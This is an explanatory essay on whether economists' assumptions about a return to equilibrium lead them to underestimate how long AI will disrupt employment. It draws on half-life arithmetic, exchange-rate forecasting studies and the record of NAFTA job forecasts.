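# Do economists underestimate how long AI's disruption of work will last?

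## How an assumed return to equilibrium sets the length of a forecast disruption

In economics, an equilibrium is a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. In a labor market, this means roughly that employers have the workers they want at the going wage and that people who want work at that wage have it, apart from those between jobs. Recessions, surges of imports and new machines all push a labor market out of equilibrium. Economic forecasts often assume that the market will return to it, and the assumed speed of that return determines how long the forecast disruption lasts. Whether this assumption leads economists to underestimate how long AI will disrupt work matters for policy, because a government that expects two hard years will plan differently from one that expects twenty.

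A prior is what a forecaster believes before looking at the data. An equilibrium prior is the belief that a disturbed market will return to a known resting point at a certain speed. A forecaster can be right about the resting point and wrong about the speed, or the reverse. Economists tend to feel surer of the resting point. Villani (2009), in *Steady-state priors for vector autoregressions*, showed how to build a belief about the resting point into a common type of forecasting model, on the grounds that it is something economists "usually claim to know relatively well".

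Economists' beliefs about the speed of return are vaguer, though researchers have measured them at least once. Kilian and Zha (1999), in *Quantifying the Half-Life of Deviations from PPP*, asked 22 economists how fast exchange rates return to purchasing power parity (PPP), the rate at which the same goods cost the same in two countries. On average, the economists thought half of the gap would most likely close in about four years, but they also gave some weight to much longer times. The exchange-rate data alone pointed to a somewhat faster return, so assuming a return to equilibrium doesn't necessarily lead economists to expect it too soon. The assumption can even improve forecasts. Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek (2015), in *Real Exchange Rate Forecasting and PPP*, forecast currencies better by fixing a reasonable speed in advance than by estimating one.

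The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, publishes a forecast that shows both beliefs. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that unemployment will fall from 4.6 percent in 2026 to 4.5 percent in 2027, 4.4 percent in 2028 and 4.2 percent in 2032. The endpoint is 4.2 percent, CBO's estimate of the unemployment that remains without the effects of the business cycle. The speed is the rate at which the gap between forecast unemployment and that endpoint closes, from 0.4 points in 2026 to 0.2 points in 2028.

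The forecast return to equilibrium may come partly from the method. In an earlier outlook, running to 2025, CBO estimated the effects of the business cycle for only about the first half of the ten years. For the rest, it assumed that output would grow at the same rate as potential output (the most the economy can sustainably produce) and stay about half a percent below it. This is reasonable, because nobody can predict the timing of a recession eight years ahead, but it means the forecast could not show a gap closing slowly in those later years, whatever had caused it.

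### Half-life and total loss

Take the employment-to-population ratio, the share of people of working age who have a job. Unlike the unemployment rate, it also falls when people stop looking for work. Suppose a shock pushes the ratio below its resting point, and suppose the same fraction of the gap, ρ (the Greek letter rho), survives each year. Then:

gap after h years = initial gap × ρ^h

The half-life is the time it takes for half of the gap to close. Setting ρ^h equal to one half and solving for h gives:

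half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(ρ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. *Confidence intervals for half-life deviations from Purchasing Power Parity* (Rossi, 2001) gives this formula for exchange rates, and it applies unchanged to employment. The half-life is one year if half of the gap remains after each year, and eight years if about 92 percent remains.

To find how much work the economy loses along the way, let the gap shrink continuously and add up the whole area under the curve:

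total loss = initial gap × half-life / ln 2

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the total is the same as if the full initial gap had lasted 1.44 half-lives and then closed at once. The total is measured in point-years, where one point-year is one percent of the working-age population without work for one year. The totals for a 2-point fall in the employment ratio are as follows.

| Half-life | Share of the gap that closes each year | Gap left after five years | Total loss |
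|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 0.06 points | 2.9 point-years |
| 2 years | 29% | 0.35 points | 5.8 point-years |
| 4 years | 16% | 0.84 points | 11.5 point-years |
| 8 years | 8% | 1.30 points | 23.1 point-years |

In a labor market with a million people of working age, the shock in every row of that table puts 20,000 of them out of work. With a half-life of one year, the labor market eventually loses about 29,000 years of employment; with a half-life of eight years, it loses about 230,000. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the size of the shock and on an eventual full recovery, but differ eightfold on the employment lost. Closing nine tenths of the gap takes 3.3 half-lives, or more than 25 years if the half-life is eight years.

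AI may displace workers over many years rather than all at once. If it put another 0.5% of the working-age population out of work each year, the employment gap would grow until as many people were returning to work each year as were losing their jobs. By the same arithmetic, the gap would level off at about 0.7 percentage points with a half-life of one year, and about 5.8 points with a half-life of eight. A slow return would then appear as persistently high joblessness, and would not look like a slow recovery at the time.

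When ρ is close to one, a small change in it has a large effect on the half-life. If the share of a gap that survives each year rises from 90 to 95 percent, the half-life rises from 6.6 years to 13.5. Telling those two rates apart takes a long run of data, which is often unavailable. Rossi found that for most currencies the plausible half-lives ranged from four to six quarters at the low end to infinity at the high end. When the data allow such a wide range, the forecaster's prior determines the speed of return.

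An economy makes many adjustments toward equilibrium at once, so the half-life of one adjustment is a poor guide to when employment will recover and does not show whether it will. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026), economists affiliated with the AI firm micro1, model an economy in which existing products grow toward their new best scale at a rate of 0.2 a year, a half-life of 3.47 years. A sudden jump in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent, and hours return to their starting level after about three years. Without that growth in existing products, hours still recover because new products replace old ones, but the recovery takes about eleven years. If the rate stays at 0.2 but people respond to higher incomes by working less, hours are still half a percent below their starting level in year fifteen.

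### Three ways to expect too short a disruption

A forecaster can leave out the adjustment period altogether by using comparative statics, which compares the economy before a shock with the economy after full adjustment. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory on AI and employment and finds that most current frameworks work this way, although in reality workers who lose their jobs face spells of unemployment, mismatched skills and wages that adjust slowly. The simplest growth models in the review assume full employment, so new technology cannot produce unemployment in them.

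Comparative statics may be sound as an account of where things end up, but reading the result as a forecast for the next five years assumes a half-life of zero. This mistake is easy to make when forecasts carry no dates. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* panel of economists in which five, including Chandar, expected AI to bring net job losses, eight expected no change and two expected growth. The question gave no time horizon. Chandar had about 50 years in mind and expected losses mostly because people in a much richer economy will choose to work less. That answer leaves open a "messy middle" of slow, disruptive adjustment, which Chandar regards as a real risk and which the panel's tally does not measure.

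Other forecasters do include a path of adjustment but make it too fast, an error that a half-life measures directly. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) gives a reason to be careful about borrowing a speed from an earlier episode. After 1900, employment in the US occupations most tied to manufacturing grew quickly relative to other occupations. The occupations most tied to computers and communications saw no such relative growth between 1980 and 2000, even though their relative wages rose fast. These data cover only part of any adjustment, namely how quickly workers moved into the occupations that gained. Still, a forecaster in 1980 who had used the speed of the earlier transition would have been wrong by decades.

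The remaining error is to assume that employment will return to its earlier level when it never does. Economists use the word hysteresis for lasting damage to employment from a shock that has ended. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, shows in theory how AI could do such damage. Workers who lose routine jobs enter retraining, which has limited places at any one time. Faster adoption of AI does not increase the total number who lose their jobs, but more of them lose their jobs at once, retraining runs out of places, and some workers leave the labor force for good.

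Even a small permanent loss soon outweighs the temporary one. In the earlier example, employment's place in the calculation is taken by a 2-point fall with a one-year half-life. If half a point of that fall is permanent and the rest fades at the same rate, the temporary part adds about 2.2 point-years, most of it in the first few years. The permanent part adds half a point-year every year, so after two decades the total is about 12 point-years, compared with the 2.9 that a forecaster who expected full recovery would have predicted.

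In practice, it can be very hard to tell a gap that never closes from one that closes slowly. A 2-point gap with a half-life of 30 years would still be about 1.6 points wide after ten years. Kilian and Zha call the question of permanence "inherently uninteresting" economically, because the important question is how much of the gap closes over the years that matter to policymakers. That seems right for a ten-year budget, but less so for a pension system or a 30-year-old worker.

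The equilibrium can also shift for reasons unrelated to the shock. CBO expects the US labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 because the make-up of the population is changing. If we measured AI's effect in 2036 against the 2025 rate, we would count that 0.6-point fall as lasting damage from AI. That mistake would make the disruption look longer than it was, rather than shorter.

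### Workers, places, cohorts and the nation

How quickly employment recovers from a shock depends on whose employment is measured. Persistence is how much of a shock's effect remains after a stated time, for a stated group. Suppose a town loses 1,000 factory jobs and over the next ten years gains 1,000 jobs in clinics, schools and restaurants, all taken by school leavers and newcomers. Total employment in the town has then fully recovered, even though none of the people who lost factory jobs has gone back to work.

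Something close to this happened in the United States after Chinese imports surged in the 2000s. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that the places most exposed to the imports more than regained their lost jobs after 2010, but the exposed workers on average did not recover.

The effects of a disruption can also differ between age cohorts, the groups of people born or entering work in the same years. A cohort that starts looking for work in a bad year can feel the effects for a long time, while a later one may not be affected. An economy can also adjust through its cohorts. In the computer transition that Adão and colleagues studied, the growth of the favored occupations came entirely from younger workers, not from older workers switching occupations. That type of adjustment can go no faster than one generation replaces another.

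The national figure averages over all of this, so a factory closure that ruins a county barely changes it, and hiring in a distant city can offset the loss. The figure can also improve because statistics on people of working age drop everyone who passes the upper age limit. A 58-year-old who loses a job and never works again leaves the count at 65, which slightly narrows the measured gap. The national half-life may be the right measure for a finance ministry worried about tax receipts, but it is of little use to displaced workers, meaning people who lose a job because the work has disappeared.

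### What a fair comparison requires

Testing whether economists expect disruptions to end too soon means comparing their forecasts with outcomes, so we need to know when each forecast was made and when it should come true. The *Journal* panel's answers can't be tested this way, because no outcome in any given year would prove them wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* includes a forecast that can be checked in 2030. Economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 predicted that US labor force participation would still be close to its historical trend that year.

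A forecast has to be compared with an outcome on the same measure and for the same group. The places that Autor and colleagues studied more than regained their lost jobs, yet their employment-to-population ratios fell further than elsewhere, because fewer people left or more arrived. A forecast that those places would recover would be right if judged by the number of jobs but wrong if judged by the ratio. It would be even worse to judge a forecast about national employment by what happened to factory workers, though people often do this when arguing about trade and automation.

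We also need to know why a forecast was wrong before treating the error as evidence about how fast labor markets recover. The shock may have been bigger than the forecaster expected, or a second shock may have hit before the first had faded. Many economists make conditional forecasts, which hold everything else fixed. Chandar describes the panel's answers as conditional forecasts and would hesitate to bet money on them, because everything else will certainly not stay fixed. A pandemic in year three would make such a forecast wrong without showing that its author misjudged the speed of recovery.

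The choice of cases is the step most open to bias. The best-known forecasts about jobs are the ones that went badly wrong, which is largely why people remember them. A sample of famous failures would make economists look too optimistic whatever their overall record. The sample should include cases regardless of the direction of the error, including those in which the return to equilibrium was faster than economists expected.

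CBO (2023) uses this type of procedure to review its own record. It compares its two-year and five-year forecasts with what happened, and does the same for forecasts by the Administration and a panel of about 50 private forecasters. It reports the average error separately from the average absolute error. A forecaster who is one point too high one year and one point too low the next has an average error of zero and an average absolute error of one, and so is inaccurate but not biased. The claim that economists underestimate how long disruptions last is a claim about bias, so large errors support it only if they fall mostly in the same direction.

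## Currency forecasts anchored to purchasing power parity

Exchange rates are a good place to start comparing forecasts with outcomes. Economists broadly agree that they tend to return to purchasing power parity (PPP) in the long run, decades of monthly data track that return, and surveys record what forecasters expected at the time. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100 in the United States and €80 in Germany. At PPP a euro is worth $1.25, because $100 and €80 buy the same goods. If the euro trades at $1.50 instead, the German basket costs an American $120. The real exchange rate, which adjusts for price levels in the two countries, is then 1.2, and the euro is 20 percent above PPP. The gap can close because the euro falls, because American prices rise faster than German ones, or both.

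In principle, trade should close such gaps, since people can buy goods where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive. *The Purchasing Power Parity Puzzle* (Rogoff, 1996) showed how unevenly this works. In February 1995 an ounce of gold cost between $378.81 and $379.35 in six financial centers. Two months later a Big Mac cost $5.20 in Switzerland, $2.32 in the United States and $1.05 in China. Much of a hamburger's price covers local rent and wages, which are not traded across borders. Even for goods that are, shipping and insurance add roughly 10 percent to the price, and manufacturers can keep national prices apart by refusing to honor warranties on goods bought abroad.

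By the mid-1990s economists had fairly persuasive evidence that real exchange rates return to PPP in the very long run. But only about 15 percent of any deviation seemed to disappear each year, which gives a half-life of three to five years. Rogoff's puzzle was how to reconcile this slow return with the large swings in real exchange rates from month to month. Financial causes, such as monetary shocks or changes in what investors want to hold, can explain the swings, but their effects should fade once wages and prices adjust, which should take much less than three to five years. Lasting changes in technology or tastes could explain the slow return but not the volatility.

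The level a currency returns to is also less certain than the example suggests. Governments publish price indices, not the cost of identical baskets, so economists usually have to assume that PPP held on average in some base period. The Mexican peso rose sharply in real terms in the early 1990s and collapsed at the end of 1994. Whether it looked overvalued before the collapse depended heavily on the base year, because it had also plummeted in the mid-1980s.

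The speed of return to parity has also changed over time. Rabe and Waddle estimated an average half-life of around three years for 1960 to 2015, and found that it had fallen by 1.5 to 3 years over that period. A forecaster who relied on old estimates could therefore expect too slow a return.

### The cost of assuming one year

Suppose a forecaster in the euro example assumes a half-life of one year when the true half-life is three or five years. The table compares the gap from PPP that the forecaster expects with the gap that would remain if there were no new shocks.

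| Time since the forecast | Forecast gap (half-life of 1 year) | Actual gap if the half-life is 3 years | Actual gap if the half-life is 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.0% | 15.9% | 17.4% |
| 2 years | 5.0% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.0% |

If prices in both countries do not change, the forecaster expects the euro to fall from $1.50 to about $1.31 in two years. It actually falls to between $1.41 and $1.44. The forecaster was right about the direction and the eventual level, but a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. The no-change forecast misses the two-year gap by 7.4 points if the half-life is three years and by 4.8 if it is five, while the forecast of a quick return misses by 7.6 and 10.2.

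Economists call the no-change forecast a random walk, after a process whose next step is as likely to go up as down, so that today's value is the best guess for any future date. As Ca' Zorzi and colleagues recount, Meese and Rogoff found in 1983 that macroeconomic models could not forecast exchange rates better than a random walk, which has been the standard benchmark ever since.

### German professionals and the dollar

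*Do Dollar Forecasters Believe too Much in PPP?* (Menkhoff, Rebitzky and Schröder, 2008) examines whether real forecasters expect the dollar to return to purchasing power parity too quickly. It uses unusually good data from the Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) in Mannheim, which surveys about 300 German financial professionals every month and asks where they think the dollar will stand against the euro in six months. The study covered 149 monthly surveys from December 1991 to April 2004, using the German mark before the euro existed. Respondents say only whether they expect a rise, a fall or no change, so the researchers converted the share giving each answer into an average expected percentage change.

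They then looked for a pattern in the errors:

expected change − actual change = a + b × (last month's change) + c × (PPP rate − current rate)

If forecasters give PPP the right weight, their errors should be unrelated to the currency's distance from PPP, and c should be zero. A positive c means that they overestimate the return toward PPP, forecasting too large a rise when the currency is below PPP and too large a fall when it is above. The coefficient b measures the same kind of bias in their use of recent trends. On average, the ZEW respondents relied too much on PPP but showed no such bias in their use of recent trends.

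ZEW had also asked many of the respondents to divide 100 points among three forecasting methods: fundamental analysis, which uses economic quantities such as prices and interest rates; technical analysis, which looks for patterns in past exchange rates; and the study of trading flows. People who gave fundamental analysis 80 points or more had the strongest bias toward PPP. Those who gave it 40 or fewer had a weaker bias, but they also overestimated how much recent trends would continue. All the groups expected too much reversion, but only when the exchange rate was far from PPP.

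The forecasters who believed most firmly in an equilibrium were the most biased toward it, and the bias appeared when the market was furthest from equilibrium. This is about the closest parallel in the currency literature to the charge that economists underestimate how long AI's disruption of work will last. But the groups of forecasters were about equally accurate overall. All had larger errors than the random walk, though they predicted the direction of change better than chance.

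Six months is also a short horizon for testing a belief in PPP. With a half-life of four years, only about 8 percent of a gap closes in six months, so a currency 20 percent above PPP should fall by less than 2 percentage points. ZEW's respondents typically regarded about 3 percent as the smallest change worth noticing, so someone with the right belief about the speed should have answered "no change". If a respondent answered "down" because they believed the currency was bound to fall eventually, the data would show them as expecting a fall of more than 3 percent within six months. The results held up when the researchers tried other thresholds around 3 percent, but no threshold can show when a respondent expected the fall to happen.

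Some evidence suggests that respondents did have a longer period in mind. In *Investor sentiment in the dollar market*, Menkhoff and Rebitzky used data from the same survey up to August 2005 and subtracted the share of respondents who expected a weaker dollar from the share who expected a stronger one. They tested how well this balance predicted the dollar over horizons from one month to five years, after allowing for interest rates, inflation and other economic data. The balance had no predictive value up to 12 months, began to help at around 24 to 30 months, and was statistically significant from month 32 onward. The survey asked about the next six months, and respondents got the direction right, but the movement took more than two years to appear.

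This is what we would expect to see if forecasters held an equilibrium prior with too short a half-life. But the evidence is weaker than the number of surveys suggests, because fewer than 14 years of data on one exchange rate contain only about five separate 32-month periods. The researchers used simulation to correct for the overlap between periods, but that doesn't add more swings of the dollar away from PPP and back.

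The survey also casts doubt on a single half-life. Respondents leaned strongly toward a return to PPP only when the exchange rate was more than about 16 percent away from it. Dick and Menkhoff likewise found that professionals expect a return only when the rate is far from PPP. They may be right, since several studies that Menkhoff and Rebitzky cite found that exchange rates show little tendency to return when they are near PPP and return faster when they are further away. The bias in the earlier study would then be an exaggeration of a real pattern.

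Attention to economic fundamentals can also improve a forecast. *Individual exchange rate forecasts and expected fundamentals* found that professionals who forecast interest rates well also forecast exchange rates better. The link was stronger when exchange rates were far from PPP, the same conditions in which Menkhoff, Rebitzky and Schröder found the bias.

### Why a fixed speed beat an estimated one

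For exchange rates, estimating the speed of adjustment from data turned out to be a poor remedy for a wrong belief about it. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues forecast the real exchange rates of nine major currencies from 1990 to 2012, each against a basket of other currencies, using only the previous 15 years of monthly data for each forecast. In one model, they assumed that the rate would return to its 15-year average with a half-life of five years. This figure came from the slow end of Rogoff's range, which rested on data from before 1990, so the forecasts did not rely on hindsight. In a second model of the same form, they estimated the speed from the 15 years of data.

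With the five-year half-life, the model beat the random walk for seven of the nine currencies, all except the Australian and Canadian dollars. The researchers also tried half-lives of one, three and ten years. The table below averages their results over the nine currencies. Each figure is the model's average squared error divided by the random walk's, so a figure below one means the model beat a forecast of no change.

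| Half-life in the model | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 5 years | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 10 years | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Estimated from 15 years of data | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

The top row shows the forecaster from the euro example. Expecting a quick return made the forecasts worse than no forecast for the first two years. The same model did well at five years, because by then the actual, slower return had covered much of the distance. Erring toward a slow return was much safer, because a slow model stays close to today's value and can't go far wrong quickly. A ten-year half-life did about as well as a five-year one at short horizons and lost only some of the gain at long ones.

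The estimated speed did so badly because the gap drifts for years at a time, so fifteen years of monthly data contain only a few complete swings. Suppose the true share of a gap that survives each month is 0.98, which gives a half-life of just under three years. By the usual formula, an estimate from 180 months of data will typically miss by about 0.015 in either direction. An estimate of 0.965 implies a half-life of about 19 months, while 0.995 implies more than 11 years. The error then compounds over every month of the forecast.

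A fixed five-year half-life is almost certainly wrong too, but only by a limited amount. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues worked out the expected errors mathematically and found that assuming five years beats both the estimated model and the random walk when the true half-life is between one and ten years. If the true half-life is longer than three years, the estimated model does worse than even the random walk. They also tried starting from five years and letting the data revise that figure. For six of the nine currencies, the one-month forecasts got steadily worse as the data were given more weight.

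The forecasts still fail if they assume the wrong long-run level for the exchange rate. When the researchers extended the test to 18 more currencies, the five-year model beat the random walk for nine, did about as well for six and did worse for three. It did worst for Portugal, where its squared error five years ahead was more than three times that of the random walk. The most likely reason is that Portugal's real exchange rate had moved permanently away from its old average, while the model kept forecasting a return to it. The model failed in the same way for Greece and Taiwan, but less severely.

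### Banks that got two years roughly right

*Long-Horizon Exchange Rate Expectations* (Kremens, Martin and Varela, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a general bias toward quick returns. It uses monthly forecasts for six currencies against the US dollar: the Australian and Canadian dollars, the euro, the pound, the yen and the Korean won. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, which surveys mainly global banks and investors. Unlike ZEW, it asks for a numerical forecast with a two-year horizon.

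The researchers compared these forecasts with what happened, allowing for the difference in interest rates between the two countries. A coefficient of one on the survey would mean that currencies moved, on average, as far as forecasters expected. A lower coefficient would mean that they moved less, as we would expect if forecasters predicted changes too soon. The coefficient was 0.73 for forecasts made between December 2009 and March 2019, and 0.87 for a longer sample starting in December 1994. Neither differs significantly from one. Interest rates alone explained 3.1 percent of the variation in currency movements after 2009, and adding the survey raised this to 16.9 percent.

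More than four fifths of the variation remained unexplained, but this is a good result for currency forecasting. The two-year forecasts also beat the random walk, with squared errors 19 percent smaller after 2009 and 13 percent smaller over the longer sample, although both margins are at the edge of statistical significance. The coefficients are also uncertain, and the range around 0.73 includes 0.5, which would mean currencies moved only half as far as forecast.

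The forecasts' response to the real exchange rate is a more direct check on belief in PPP. When a currency was one standard deviation more expensive in real terms, forecasters lowered the two-year return they expected from it, beyond what interest rates implied, by about 1.8 percentage points. In a similar regression, actual returns were lower by about 3.7 points. Taken at face value, the gap suggests that these forecasters believed too little in PPP. The comparison is rough, because the two regressions include slightly different variables and nobody could have known the second figure in advance, but it points the opposite way from the ZEW results.

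The same forecasters did poorly over shorter periods. Their coefficients were about 0.09 at one and three months and 0.24 at twelve months, none distinguishable from zero. Belief in PPP can't explain this, because the real exchange rate had little influence on these short forecasts and became a significant influence only at two years. The two-year forecasts, scaled down to a shorter period, also predicted the next few months better than the same institutions' forecasts for those months. Kremens and colleagues call this a puzzle. The predictable part of the movement seems to have been spread fairly evenly over the two years, yet the forecasters left it out of their short-term forecasts.

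Other work on the same surveys is less favorable to the forecasts. In *Rationality and Forecasting Accuracy of Exchange Rate Expectations*, Ince and Molodtsova examined 33 currencies individually from 2004 to 2012. Forecasts were more accurate at longer horizons, in both the size of the errors and the direction of change. But for developed countries, the bias was strong at three months, smaller at twelve and larger again at 24, and for developing countries the forecasts were biased at every horizon. Nine years is a short period for judging two-year forecasts of a single currency, and a biased forecast doesn't necessarily predict too fast a return to parity. Even so, the success that Kremens and colleagues report may depend partly on pooling six currencies and on the years they studied.

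The German and global surveys can both be right. They cover different people and mostly different years. PPP also pulls on exchange rates so weakly over six months that a forecaster who mentions it at all is likely to overstate it, but over two years the pull is large enough to matter. Whether a belief in equilibrium looks like an error can therefore depend on the forecast horizon in the survey question.

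### How far the analogy goes

Currency forecasts show why anyone forecasting work should justify the equilibrium they expect separately from the speed of return to it. A forecaster can be right to expect a return and still do worse over two years than someone who expects no change, if the return is slow. The evidence is mixed on whether people who believe in an equilibrium expect it too soon. The ZEW respondents probably did, the banks in the Consensus Economics survey did not clearly do so at two years, and the economists whom Kilian and Zha questioned leaned, if anything, toward too slow a return.

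The half-life of three to five years for real exchange rates gives neither an upper nor a lower limit for how long employment takes to recover. An exchange rate is a price, and traders can move it all the way back to PPP in an afternoon if enough of them change their minds. A displaced machinist has to find a vacancy, and may have to retrain or move to another city first. A currency that has been overvalued for five years is no harder to sell than one that became overvalued yesterday, but machinists get older while they search, and employers may come to doubt their skills.

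Recovery also means something different for employment than for currencies. Once the euro returns to PPP, the gap is gone, but an employment ratio can recover even when the displaced workers do not. A bad currency forecast mostly moves money from one trader to another, whereas years spent out of work are a loss to society as a whole.

Earlier researchers had measured how fast exchange rates adjust, using more than a hundred years of data, so Ca’ Zorzi and colleagues could fix a sensible speed in advance and then test it on nine currencies over two decades. Nobody has a comparable record of labor markets adjusting to AI. The old employment rate is also a less secure anchor for forecasts than purchasing power parity, because AI may change how many people want to work and how many employers want to hire. If it does, a forecast of a return to that rate could fail, as the forecasts for Portugal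 did, even if the forecaster chose the speed carefully.

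## Forecasts for the North American Free Trade Agreement

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) began removing most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico in January 1994. It is a closer parallel to AI than currencies are, because forecasters had to consider what would happen to workers. *Estimating the Effects of NAFTA* (Arnold, 1993), a Congressional Budget Office review from June 1993, compared 19 studies of the agreement. Thirteen of them used general equilibrium models, in which all the markets in an economy respond to one another. Ten of those used comparative statics, which compares the economy before a change with the economy after it has adjusted, so they left out the years of adjustment.

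### Why the models could not forecast unemployment

Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, explain how economists build a model of this kind. They divide each country into industries that buy from one another and use labor and capital to make goods. One household stands for the whole population. It rents its labor and capital to firms and spends the income. The economists set the model's parameters so that it reproduces a real year's data, then change the tariffs and solve for the wages and prices at which supply equals demand in every market. For the labor market, this means:

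workers hired by industry 1 + workers hired by industry 2 + … = labor force

Suppose a country has 100 workers, 40 in apparel and 60 in machinery. After a tariff cut, apparel firms would hire only 30 workers at the old wage and machinery firms would hire 65, leaving five people without jobs. The model then lowers the wage until firms would hire all 100 workers, perhaps 32 in apparel and 68 in machinery. The result is a slightly lower wage and eight workers moved from apparel to machinery. Unemployment is zero before and after this tariff cut, and would be for any other, because the equation rules it out.

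Arnold acknowledged that most of the modelers fixed employment at the size of the labor force and solved for the wage, because these models suit a long run in which wages have had time to adjust. One study, by Roland-Holst, Reinert and Shiells, instead fixed the wage and let employment vary. It forecast a 1.8 percent rise in US employment, part of which came from an earlier agreement with Canada. Arnold thought a fixed wage was the wrong assumption for the United States, where "markets have functioned very well for many decades". Even this model gave only an endpoint and did not estimate how many years it would take to get there.

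Three of the studies used models that run through time, but at least two of those also held employment fixed. The three traced how investment in Mexico would build up, but did not estimate how long a laid-off worker would look for work. Economists knew of this omission at the time. Clarete, Trela and Whalley argued for general equilibrium models that included short-term adjustment costs, though they suspected that those costs might be small. The Center for Immigration Studies, an advocacy group, complained in 1993 that two of the studies the Bush administration relied on assumed full employment.

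### The forecasts for jobs and wages

Most of the studies in Arnold's review put NAFTA's effect on US wages at less than 1 percent in either direction. Three gave enough detail to work out how many jobs would move from shrinking industries to growing ones. The totals were 29,800, 32,400 and 55,300 over many years. In the 1980s, by comparison, between 1.5 million and 2.7 million US workers a year lost their jobs permanently and involuntarily.

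The best-known jobs forecast used a simpler method. It came from Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, whose work the Economic Policy Institute, a critic of NAFTA, called the most widely quoted study in favor of the agreement. Hufbauer and Schott looked at 31 earlier cases of developing countries opening up their economies and estimated that by 1995, NAFTA and Mexico's other reforms would add $16.7 billion to annual US exports to Mexico and $7.7 billion to imports from it. They multiplied the $9 billion difference by 14,500 jobs per billion dollars, which gives about 130,000 new US jobs. Hufbauer raised the figure to about 171,000 by 1995, compared with 1990, in *North American Free Trade Agreement*, an article written before ratification.

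The most pessimistic forecast in Arnold's review used the same kind of arithmetic. Prestowitz and colleagues at the Economic Strategy Institute expected a US trade deficit with Mexico of $13.5 billion to $30 billion by 1999. Assuming that each billion dollars of deficit would eliminate 30,000 jobs, they forecast 400,000 to 900,000 lost jobs.

Citizens Trade Campaign's *Pro-Nafta Forecasts Have Failed Spectacularly* (2011) quotes Hufbauer and Schott's 1993 prediction that the United States would have a trade surplus with Mexico of $7 billion to $9 billion a year by 1995, but it ran a deficit that year. Much of the swing followed the collapse of the peso at the end of 1994, which made Mexican goods cheaper. However, the Economic Policy Institute had already noted that the surplus in early 1993 was only about half as large as a year before.

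Hufbauer and Schott's ratio implied that a trade deficit would reduce employment, yet US unemployment fell from about 7 percent in 1993 to about 4 percent in 2000. This supports Arnold's objection to both jobs forecasts, that no fixed number of jobs goes with each billion dollars of trade. The United States had also run large deficits at full employment in the 1980s. But Arnold assumed that the trade balance can affect employment in the short term and that the effect disappears in the long term as wages adjust, and did not say how long the short term lasts.

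### The belief that adjustment was short and cheap

Economists had some evidence for expecting a quick adjustment. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, cites studies from 1972 and 1980 that put the costs of adjusting to freer trade at less than 4 percent of the long-run benefits. A 1990 study of protected US industries, including textiles, steel and cars, put these costs at 1.5 percent of the gains.

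In *Adjusting to trade policy reform*, a 1999 World Bank paper, Matusz and Tarr reviewed this literature and found that nearly all of it reached similar conclusions. They reasoned that the costs of adjustment end when workers find new jobs, while the benefits grow with the economy. They also wrote that "Unemployment doesn't last long", especially for workers whose old jobs paid little, and that normal labor turnover often exceeds the number of jobs lost to trade. In their introduction, though, they acknowledged that economists had written little and knew little about the size and duration of adjustment costs.

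The comparison with turnover, which Arnold also made, shows that the losses would be a small share of the national total, but it doesn't show how quickly a sewing-machine operator will find work in a town where the other large employers also make clothes. Ordinary turnover is spread across the country and comes with ordinary hiring, whereas the jobs most exposed to a tariff cut are often close together.

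Economists were confident in public too. More than 300 of them signed a letter supporting NAFTA that called predictions of an exodus of US jobs to Mexico "without basis". According to *The effect of free-trade agreements on local employment and politics* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2020), the signers argued that Mexico was too small and the tariff cuts too gradual to do much harm.

### Testing the models against actual trade

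*An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe 2003, final version 2005), the best-known evaluation of these models, compared the forecasts of three of the most prominent ones with what happened to trade after the agreement. The models "drastically underestimated" how much trade within North America would grow, and they missed much of the variation across industries.

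Kehoe's later talk, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, concentrated on a model of Mexico by Horacio Sobarzo that Kehoe had also worked on. The table gives some of the results for growth in Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada, relative to the size of Mexico's economy.

| Industry | Model's forecast | Actual growth, 1989–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonelectrical machinery | 20.7% | 115.8% |
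| Iron and steel | 17.7% | 92.0% |
| Wood | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Textiles | −1.2% | 131.3% |
| Chemicals | −2.7% | 218.5% |
| Tobacco | −11.6% | 575.5% |

Across all 21 industries, the correlation between forecast and outcome was −0.12, so the forecasts did not help predict which industries would grow most.

Kehoe traces much of the failure to how the models treated imports. Each model used an elasticity, a number that sets how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of 3, a 10 percent fall in the price of an import raises its sales relative to the domestic version by about 37 percent. If Mexico buys $100 million of an American product, the model adds roughly $37 million. If Mexico buys none, the model adds nothing, because 37 percent of zero is zero. But trade grew disproportionately in goods that the countries had previously traded very little or not at all. Kehoe found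 that the share of such goods in an industry predicted the growth of its trade much better, with a correlation of 0.47, though the method was devised with hindsight.

A better choice of elasticity might also have helped. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, fed data from around 1990 into GTAP, a general equilibrium model that governments still use. With every elasticity set to 8, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.9, leaving out the small trade between Canada and Mexico. With every elasticity set to 3, the model predicted far less trade growth than occurred. But when Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach tested GTAP on four later trade agreements, using a different measure of trade growth, the correlations averaged zero.

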